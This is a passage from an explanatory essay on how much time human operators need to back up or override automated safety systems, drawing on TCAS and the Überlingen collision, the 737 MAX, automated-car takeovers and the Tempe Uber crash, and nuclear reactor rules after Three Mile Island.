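Even on the generous measure, about two-thirds of pilots don't climb or descend as TCAS requires. Slow reactions explain only part of this. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to a climb advisory after eight seconds, 20 still had not responded after twelve, and for another 13 the advisory had ended. The study did not examine why. The FAA attributes most such cases to pilots who could see the other aircraft. Lack of practice may also matter. The European data contain one advisory per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years, and the skill could fade as Bainbridge described.

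TCAS still helps a great deal. The FAA's safety studies found that it would prevent more than 90% of critical near-collisions, although it would also cause a few. But this benefit depends on how the pilots respond. In 84% of the European encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, so the other crew had no advisory to act on if the first responded poorly.

### The last fifty seconds at Überlingen

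On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The Zurich controller handling both aircraft was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years, and he noticed the conflict too late to keep the required separation. In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, used cockpit and radar recordings to reconstruct what happened next.

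| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 33 | Copilot points out the climb advisory; commander answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
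| 30 | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction; crew acknowledges it | |
| 27 | Pilot pushes the nose down again | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports the TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display for more than a minute, and they responded immediately to the controller's instruction rather than the climb advisory. The copilot who pointed out the advisory had no official role on the flight. The controller then added to the confusion by telling the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

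Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The aircraft met about 1,100 feet below their original altitude. If either had stayed level while the other descended, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart, and farther apart if the Tupolev had climbed. In the last seconds it hardly matters which aircraft descends as long as the other doesn't, so two reasonable authorities can be more dangerous than one if each directs a different aircraft.

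The contradiction was hard to correct because the controller and TCAS worked at different speeds. The controller needed almost eight seconds to speak his first instruction, and TCAS issued the opposite advisory just before he finished. The TCAS units exchanged messages every second, but he did not receive them and could learn of an advisory only if a crew reported it by radio. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it. Meanwhile, the Tupolev's crew had to decide whether to obey the controller or TCAS during the seconds that TCAS's designers had allowed for moving the controls.

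This doesn't mean airliners would be safer without TCAS. It exists because controllers sometimes miss a conflict, as this one did, and a backup that depended on the controller would have failed with him. But an independent backup can contradict the system it backs up, so someone has to decide in advance which one pilots should follow. The BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The problem was already known. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), published that same month, describes an earlier case in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to descend and, seconds later, TCAS told the oncoming aircraft to descend as well.

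The rules now explicitly require pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicts with the controller's instructions, unless doing so would endanger the flight or they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not give them a contrary instruction. This gives precedence to the faster system, and the TCAS units on the two aircraft have already coordinated which way each will go.

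The accident also exposed the TCAS software's assumption that pilots would follow its advice. TCAS could reverse that advice, which would have sent the Boeing up and the Tupolev down. According to Kuchar and Drumm, the Tupolev's unit controlled whether to reverse because it had the lower address. It calculated the future separation as if its own crew were climbing as advised, so it predicted a safe outcome until the last few seconds. Version 7.1 later added logic for cases in which one aircraft flies against its advisory and both end up climbing or descending. Eurocontrol had estimated that the older logic could lead to a mid-air collision in Europe about once every four years.

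### When the machine flies the manoeuvre

One way to remove the pilot's delay is to let the autopilot follow the advisory. The FAA's general procedure is instead to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. With Airbus's AP/FD TCAS function, an engaged autopilot flies the manoeuvre while the pilots watch and can take over. If they are flying by hand, the function shows them the vertical speed to aim for. Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre moves the human from in the loop to on the loop, and the assumed five-second reaction time matters much less.

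Airbus has a second function that prevents some advisories. Two-thirds of the advisories in the European study told crews to level off, often because an aircraft was climbing or descending fast towards an altitude only 1,000 feet from another aircraft. The aircraft was going to level off in time, but TCAS could not detect that. Slowing the climb or descent earlier avoids the false alarm. Guidance already recommends this, but the FAA found that most pilots did not do it, so Airbus's software does it automatically when there is traffic nearby.

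In fighter jets, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and pulls up. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. Pilots can override it, but they don't have to approve the recovery.

According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, one of the main design requirements is that the automatic recovery system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. In practice it waits until after an alert pilot would have pulled up. A warning has to come earlier, to give the pilot time to respond. If a diving jet loses 500 feet per second, a warning that allows the pilot two seconds must sound 1,000 feet above the point where an automatic recovery has to begin. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so such a warning would interrupt them repeatedly, and they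 would learn to ignore it or turn it off. An automatic system that acts at the last moment rarely interferes with a pilot who knows what he is doing.

The method also works when the pilot cannot respond to a warning, however early it comes. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration in an F-16 and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

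The US Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its F-16s in September 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft by late 2024. That was already more people than the Air Force had expected before installation, when, according to DefenceTalk, it forecast 10 people and 14 aircraft saved over the remaining life of the F-16. The manufacturer's count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, but the individual saves are fairly convincing, since an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot has few other ways to recover.

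The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent because the other aircraft is also moving and has its own pilot. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that the laboratory and its partners have nevertheless developed an automatic system for these collisions and combined it with the ground system.

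### The seconds assumed for the 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, pilots were the backup for a machine that acted by itself. Boeing had added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

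In its safety assessment, Boeing considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but assumed that the pilots would recognise and counter this. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft notes that federal guidance allowed four seconds for them to do so. One of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. MCAS could tilt the tail surface by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. A pilot who stopped it after four seconds would have had to correct about one degree, and one who took ten seconds the full 2.5.

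The assumption also affected the design. Boeing counted on a prompt response from pilots, so it rated the failure as less serious than it otherwise would have. Less serious failures need less protection, so the design in effect relied on the pilots' expected reaction instead of a second sensor.

Boeing had checked the assumption in simulator tests. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots in those tests faced the unwanted nose-down movement, but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real flights, the sensor's false readings also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several apparent problems was pulling the nose down. If they corrected it with the trim switches on the control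 column, MCAS paused for five seconds and started again, which happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moves the tail surface and landed safely. But an assessment that relies on pilots has to hold for nearly every crew. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, quoted in AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), said that neither accident crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected. The NTSB left the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

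The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It said Boeing should reassess the MAX's safety wherever the company had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts a crew might face at once. The FAA should have other manufacturers do the same. It should also work with human-factors experts to develop better methods for testing such assumptions, and require manufacturers to use them. Finally, it should set standards for cockpit systems that help pilots see which of several alerts matters most.

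Pilots on the MAX were a weaker backup than the assumed reaction time implied, because nobody had measured that time under realistic conditions. TCAS also assumes a response that most pilots don't achieve when they have to climb or descend, yet it prevents many collisions. This is partly because a delay does less harm with TCAS. A pilot who starts climbing late still gains 25 feet every second, whereas a crew that was slow to diagnose MCAS had to deal with a fault that kept recurring. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) covers TCAS's successor, ACAS X, whose designers treat the pilot's delay as uncertain instead of fixing it at five seconds.

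A fast reaction is also not enough by itself. At Überlingen, both crews were moving the controls within two seconds of the resolution advisories, well within the five seconds TCAS allows, but one crew was following the wrong instruction.

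## Drivers: taking back control from an automated car

TCAS gives pilots five seconds to start a manoeuvre, and they are trained professionals already in charge of the aircraft. The driver of an automated car may have no special training and may be reading a magazine when the car signals them to take over. How closely the driver must watch the road depends on the level of automation. In a partially automated car, the driver must watch it constantly. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may do something else but must take over when alerted, for example because the lane markings have disappeared or a lorry has dropped its load.

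Researchers use "time budget" to mean the time between the request to take over and the moment when the car reaches the obstacle or the limit of what it can handle. "Takeover time" is the time the driver needs to take back control.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and situations ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation of these averages was 1.45 seconds, which does not include differences between drivers within each group. The studies left out drivers who never responded, so the true average is longer.

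Takeover times vary partly because some drivers choose to take longer. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency, because people with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their position first. A fast takeover may therefore be a sign of danger, and some of the fastest involved violent braking or steering.

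Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover in the same experiment. Ordinary drivers may go months without a takeover request, so they get little of this practice. In *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues studied takeovers on real roads and concluded that drivers need repeated exposure before they can resume control with ease.

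Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control without time pressure. They told 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph to take over on request, but only when they felt it was safe. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reports a median of 4.57 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.06 seconds for those reading *National Geographic*. The slowest response, 25.75 seconds, came from a driver who wasn't reading and may have been waiting for a good moment. Requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so even the drivers who were reading knew to expect another.

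The table converts these times into distances at 70 mph and at 130 km/h (81 mph), assuming that the car keeps a constant speed.

| Takeover | Time | Distance at 70 mph | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the meta-analysis | 2.72 s | 85 m | 98 m |
| No deadline, not reading: median | 4.57 s | 143 m | 165 m |
| No deadline, reading: median | 6.06 s | 190 m | 219 m |
| No deadline, reading: slowest | 20.99 s | 657 m | 758 m |
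| No deadline, not reading: slowest | 25.75 s | 806 m | 930 m |

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take back control before the car reaches an obstacle. At 70 mph, the car travels 219 metres in that time, so a driver who took 6.06 seconds to take over would have 29 metres left to avoid the obstacle. People can respond faster when they have to, but Eriksson warned in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that such short notice might make them swerve or brake harshly. That may be acceptable to avoid a crash, but not in a routine handover, such as when a car leaves the motorway.

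### Hands on the wheel

Researchers also disagree about when a takeover ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles. Some count the takeover as complete when the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Others count it as complete at the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the second measure because getting hands and feet into position is partly a reflex and takes about as long in an easy situation as in a difficult one.

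Even a deliberate turn of the wheel doesn't show that the driver has understood the scene. Someone who steers around a stopped car has taken over by either definition, even if he hasn't noticed the motorcycle in the next lane. Drivers can also need much longer to regain good control than to take over. In an experiment with 31 drivers, they took over in about two seconds at 30 to 50 mph. But at 20 to 30 mph some measures of their driving took 15 to 20 seconds to return to normal, and at 50 mph their driving did not fully recover during the test.

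This is why a time budget has to be much longer than the takeover time. From researchers' recommended budgets, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a further 6 seconds for the driver to get the situation under control. They propose that cars predict how long a particular driver will need and add such a buffer. But drivers may treat a request that comes too early as a false alarm. A car may also detect a hazard too late to give the driver the predicted time. If its sensors detect a fallen load 200 metres ahead, a driver at 70 mph has 6.4 seconds, however distracted he is. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors and advise against using handheld devices where a takeover could be urgent.

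### What the car must do if nobody responds

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system needs the driver to take over, it must give a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", switching on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop. It normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

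Ten seconds is long enough for the typical driver in either study, though not for the slowest. The car continues to steer and keep its distance throughout the ten seconds and the stop that follows. If the driver doesn't respond, a car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres before it starts to brake and 163 metres while braking, so it stops after about 19 seconds and 524 metres. The two slowest drivers in Eriksson's experiment would have responded after the car had stopped. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there.

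The regulation also requires the car to brake by itself, with full force if necessary, when only hard braking can prevent a collision. How quickly the driver takes over matters most after a severe failure, such as in the brakes, when the car may begin its stop immediately but may no longer be able to carry it out properly.

The rules also require the system, while it is driving, to detect at least two signs every 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If the driver responds to a request to take over just by holding the wheel, the car hands over control only if it confirms that the driver's eyes or head are directed at the driving task. These checks can detect a sleeping driver, but not one who is looking at the road and hasn't yet understood what is happening there. The car must also switch off any entertainment on its built-in screens when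 it makes a request. It can't do the same to a phone, although handheld devices cause some of the longest delays.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The UN regulation applies only on roads that are closed to pedestrians. Uber was testing its self-driving system on city streets, with an employee supervising from the driver's seat. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

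The car's sensors detected her about six seconds before the impact, which investigators later refined to 5.6 seconds. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Releases Preliminary Report on Fatal Uber Crash* (2018) gives the car's speed at that point as 43 mph, so it was about 108 metres away. Braking at 1.7 m/s², less than half the deceleration that the UN regulation allows for a routine stop, would have stopped it in that distance.

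The system spent most of that time failing to identify what it had detected. Fortune (2018) reported that it classified Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It also failed to predict her path correctly. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports investigators' finding that the system's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.3 seconds before impact, the system determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber's set-up did not allow it to make an emergency stop. Volvo's own automatic braking was also disabled while Uber's computer was driving.

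That left the supervisor to intervene. A video from the car shows her looking down just before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She turned the wheel less than a second before the impact and braked only after it, according to Business Insider's *The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian*.

To stop the car before it hit Herzberg, the supervisor would have had to recognise the danger about 2.9 seconds before the impact. This assumes that an attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, during which a car at 43 mph covers 29 metres, and that the car then brakes at 7 m/s², which takes about another 26 metres. It is less certain whether she could have seen Herzberg by then. Herzberg wore dark clothes, and the preliminary report said that no light shone directly on the place where Herzberg crossed, although the NTSB later described the road as lit by street lamps. A slightly later reaction would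 still have reduced the speed of the collision.

A warning at 1.3 seconds would have come too late, because the average takeover time in the meta-analysis is twice as long, and those drivers were mostly responding to a clear request. The supervisor could help only if she was already watching the road and prepared to brake before she knew whether the car would. Uber had given her a monitoring job. Bainbridge pointed out that people do such work badly after half an hour, and the supervisor had been doing it for about 19 minutes on that trip. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the investigating board, called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first.

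### Braking without asking

Automatic emergency braking slows the car without waiting for the driver to react. In Tempe, braking 1.3 seconds before impact would probably have been too late to avoid the collision, but not to make it less severe. If the car was still doing 43 mph and its brakes took 0.3 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 22 mph instead of 39, with about a third of the energy.

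Like the automatic recovery system in fighter jets, emergency braking can wait until a careful driver would normally have acted, so it needn't interrupt the driver often. But it has more chances to make a mistake on the road than the jet's system has in avoiding the ground. A plastic bag may look like an obstacle, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Making the system wait until it is more certain prevents some of these false alarms, but at 43 mph the car travels almost 10 metres in every half-second of waiting.

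US regulators have decided that the benefits of automatic emergency braking justify making it compulsory. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires all new light vehicles to brake automatically, including for pedestrians, and to warn the driver of collisions ahead. The warning gives the driver a chance to respond, but the car brakes even if they don't. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, though that date may change, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. A court challenge has been on hold since February 2025 while the Department of Transportation reviews the rule, and in March 2026 the department told the court that it was preparing to propose changes.

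### Stopping first and asking later

A driverless taxi can't hand control to someone in the driver's seat. If it can't resolve a situation, such as a confusing set of traffic cones, it can stop and consult a remote worker. The worker may then take as long as an office employee would, because the deadline now depends mainly on how long the passenger and other traffic can wait, rather than on the car's movement. Stopping is also easy to reverse, because the car can drive on as soon as it has an answer.

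This works best if the car does the driving and the worker answers questions, such as whether the car may pass the cones on the left. If the worker steers remotely, the time test applies again, with a transmission delay added. At 30 mph, a car travels almost 7 metres during a half-second delay before the worker's command reaches it.

Remote help can still fail the volume test if too many cars need it at once. In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 taxis, and each asks for help once every two hours. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the company needs at least five workers. With ten on duty, most cars get help quickly. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights across the city, and all 1,000 cars ask at once. The ten workers need 50 minutes to answer them all. No single car is in danger, but together they may block traffic, including fire engines and ambulances.

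In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Draft guidance on automated driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers instructions from police officers and similar officials, who may, for example, want a stopped car to move. The manufacturer could have a remote worker intervene or let the officer drive the car away.

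Stopping can also be more dangerous than carrying on. A car that stops on a level crossing is in the path of any oncoming train. On a motorway, a following driver at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 147 metres to stop, which is too far if a bend hides the stationary car until it is 100 metres away. UN Regulation 157 therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during its minimum risk manoeuvre, which gives it a chance of reaching the hard shoulder. If the car can't change lanes safely, it stops where it is.

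## Nuclear reactor operators: the rule that gives people thirty minutes

A driverless car is usually safe once it has stopped, but the fuel in a nuclear reactor can melt after the reactor has shut down. Control rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's full-power level. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, that is 180 megawatts, which water has to carry away.

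The crew has to manage this cooling after a fault that may have set off a hundred alarms. Designers therefore have automatic systems start the cooling and keep it going while the operators work out what has gone wrong. Unlike a fighter jet's automatic recovery system, which does the whole job itself, a reactor's fast automatic response mainly gives people time to make the slower decisions.

### How long the plant must manage alone

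According to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, safety systems should start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, and nobody should then have to intervene for about 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when the control room receives a sign that the plant needs a safety system. The rule affects the size of the equipment as well as its controls. For example, if a pump delivers 4,000 litres a minute from a tank that nobody refills, the tank must hold at least 120,000 litres.

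The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), to which Germany belongs, also uses 30 minutes, but counts from the fault. German designers used the same figure. KTA's *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985), the German rule on reactor protection systems, defines a special class of alarm that obliges staff to start a protective action within a set time.

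The US standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, was more flexible. The American Nuclear Society published it in 1984 as *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, and it gave designers tests for deciding which actions they could leave to operators and which they had to automate. *Safety Related Operator Action*, by Bott and Haas, describes a 1976 trial version that varied the time with the seriousness of the event.

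| Rule | Minutes before safety may depend on operators | Exceptions and additions |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 30 | Owners of existing plants can argue for less, case by case |
| WENRA | 30 | Earlier actions need a justification, clear procedures and regular simulator practice |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | For example, 30 in the control room and 60 elsewhere in the plant | Applies to cautious safety analysis, not to best estimates |
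| US trial standard, 1976 | 10 for the more frequent events, 20 for rarer and more serious ones | The designer adds time for carrying out the action |

British inspectors may also accept less than 30 minutes for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane, whatever the fault. The rule doesn't cover severe accidents beyond what the plant's design allows for. But ONR tells inspectors to treat any reliance on quick action in such accidents with considerable caution, because operators have practised them only in exercises and limited simulations.

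### Where the minutes come from

The 30-minute figure rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes right after a fault, when they are under stress and don't yet understand the situation. A plant that needs no operator action for half an hour is less exposed to those mistakes. ONR states that the figure doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would give a different answer for each event and each plant.

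The American figures had no firmer basis. Bott and Haas, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, traced them to a "ten-minute rule" that designers and regulators often used although nobody had written it down or justified it. The first draft of the standard adopted the rule in 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, voted against that draft and suggested much longer margins, such as an hour. The committee later chose 10 and 20 minutes. It recognised that the available data could not justify those figures either, but it wanted designers to have a consistent rule.

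In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommended against relying on the standard because its technical basis was not available for review. The committee recalled this in its *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The NRC then closed the question without adopting a new time rule. The NRC's *Item B-17* explains that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

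Cost also mattered. In 1982, the NRC estimated that automating more actions would cost $72 million for 143 plants and prevent about one core melt per 2.6 million years of reactor operation. It assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, and trained operators once in 100 early in an emergency and once in 1,000 later. The NRC called the uncertainties very large. The current edition of the standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate and validate the time that each manual action needs.

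### The time-reliability curve

A fixed limit treats 29 minutes as too short and 31 as enough, but risk analysts need a probability that changes with time. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann provided one in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the NRC. Their time-reliability curve gives the probability that a control room crew still has not correctly diagnosed an abnormal event a given number of minutes after the alarms.

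| Minutes after the alarms | Probability that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (certain) |
| 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, every extra ten minutes makes failure ten times less likely:

*probability of failure = 10^(−minutes ÷ 10)*

Suppose a certain fault happens once a century in each of 400 reactors, or four times a year across all of them. If the automatic systems give operators 10 minutes, a crew will fail to diagnose the fault in time about once every two and a half years. With 30 minutes, that happens once every 250 years. Enough cooling water for another 20 minutes therefore appears to make the same operators a hundred times more reliable.

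The evidence for such a large benefit is weak. The curve came from expert judgement, and the handbook gives each value from 10 to 30 minutes an uncertainty factor of ten in both directions. The upper limit for the chance of failure at 30 minutes is therefore 1 in 100, the same as the lower limit at 10 minutes.

The curve also covers only diagnosis, and a crew that understands the fault may still leave out a necessary step. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) reports an omission rate of more than 5% among 24 crews put through ten simulator exercises, though from limited data. If crews in the example omit a vital step 5% of the time and never notice, the total chance of failure is 14.5% with 10 minutes and 5.1% with 30. The extra time then makes failure about three times less likely, instead of a hundred times.

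Most response times in these exercises were within the limits of the draft US standard. The draft allowed more time for more serious events, but crews did not take consistently longer over them. Beare and colleagues also doubted that operators first diagnose a fault and then act. Operators often respond to a symptom and work out what is wrong from how the plant reacts.

Later simulator work gave more reason to doubt that available time alone predicts success. In the International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study, 14 crews in a Norwegian simulator had to identify and isolate a leaking steam generator. In the simpler version, one crew took longer than the 20 minutes allowed. In the harder version, a broken steam pipe hid the usual signs of the leak, and half the crews took longer than 25 minutes. The curve puts the chance that a crew has not diagnosed a fault after 25 minutes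 at about 1 in 300. The comparison is slightly unfair because the crews' times included isolating the generator, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### Testing a manual action

Regulators therefore want evidence about the particular action. Engineers model the fault to find the time available, and specialists use task analysis, simulators or observation to estimate the time required. ONR also expects a margin for uncertainty in both figures. For a fault within the plant's design, the British test amounts to this, counting in minutes from the first indication:

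*the later of 30 minutes and the end of diagnosis + time to carry out the action < last moment at which starting the system still helps*

Suppose operators have to get a pump running within 45 minutes. They need 18 minutes to diagnose the fault and plan their response, and 8 to start the pump, so they could finish at minute 26. But analysts may not count on the operators acting before minute 30, so they assume the pump starts at minute 38, with seven minutes to spare. If a more confusing fault takes 35 minutes to diagnose, the operators finish at minute 43, and a small error in either estimate could make them late. If the pump has to run by minute 28, the designer of a new plant should make it start automatically, even though the crew would probably manage in time.

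Work outside the control room takes longer. When the control room orders such work, ONR wants at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, plus separate allowances for passing on the instruction, travelling and doing the work.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) reports that in 1996 the owner of the Salem plant in New Jersey shortened the time operators had for an emergency task without adequate evidence that they could finish it. After a leak, emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank, and operators have to help switch them to water that has collected inside the plant before the tank runs out. The new procedure left operators 11.3 minutes for the switch after a small leak. The owner's simulator could not reproduce the failure of an important valve, its tests with crews left out the extra steps that this failure would require, and its analysis ignored plausible operator mistakes.

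The NRC also reviews whether operators could recover from a mistake and how long that would take. ANSI/ANS-58.8 goes further and allows a manual safety action only if one wrong operation of a control would not push the plant beyond its design limits.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine shut down automatically, and the reactor followed eight seconds after the first pump stopped. A relief valve had correctly opened to let out excess pressure, but it then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve was shut. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, as the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found later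 that year.

Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure triggered the emergency cooling system, as it should have, and two large pumps began forcing about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor system. About two and a half minutes later, an operator switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The operators cut the flow because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank whose level normally shows how full the system is. They had learned never to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. About a minute after they cut the flow, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, so its level kept rising while the reactor was losing water.

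Over the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons, an average of 320 a minute. The pumps had been supplying three times that rate, but the reduced flow replaced less than a third of the loss. The commission concluded that the full flow would have prevented the damage to the core, even with the valve stuck open.

The operators took two hours and 22 minutes to close a backup valve, so they had far more than half an hour to find the leak. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones, and the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind. Extra time helps only if operators use new information to correct their first mistake, and these operators dismissed some of the best evidence. For example, they discounted the high temperature of the pipe below the valve because that pipe usually ran hot.

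A similar fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977 ended differently. Operators also interfered with the emergency cooling, but someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned in an internal memo that the same fault at full power could damage the core. Neither the company nor the NRC passed the lesson to other plants before the accident in Pennsylvania.

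### When people may overrule the machine

ONR's guide would forbid what the operators did at Three Mile Island. During the first 30 minutes, it should be impossible for operators to switch off or weaken a working safety system while the plant's signals still show that it is needed. Such a lock could have kept the pumps at Three Mile Island at full flow for almost half an hour longer, as long as the pressure stayed low enough to require it. But the lock would not have revealed the open valve, so the crew might have made the same mistake when it ended.

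But operators may still start a safety system early, or step in if one fails. At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps for the steam generators started automatically, but closed valves blocked the water until an operator discovered the problem after eight minutes and opened them. The delay made no significant difference that day, but a rule against all early intervention would have left the valves shut.

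The lock is sensible only if the machine is usually right and its action does little harm when it is wrong. On the 737 MAX, pilots had to be able to switch off the software that was pushing the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Reactor designers can reduce this risk by combining sensors, for example by requiring two out of three to agree. Emergency cooling still starts when it isn't needed, and Bott and Haas collected data on how long operators took to reset it. If a false signal persists, a lock could prevent operators from stopping the pumps, so designers also have to show that the plant can tolerate the extra water.

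AI could help most with diagnosis, for instance by picking out the few alarms that matter. That would give the crew a larger margin, but using the faster diagnosis to justify a smaller water tank would be risky. A program that relied on the valve light at Three Mile Island would have misled the crew more quickly, and they would still have needed time to discover the mistake. In a joint paper in September 2024, British, American and Canadian regulators proposed considering both how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed. On both counts, software that ranks alarms should be easier to approve than software that can turn down a cooling pump.

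## Doctors: from defibrillators to tissue slides

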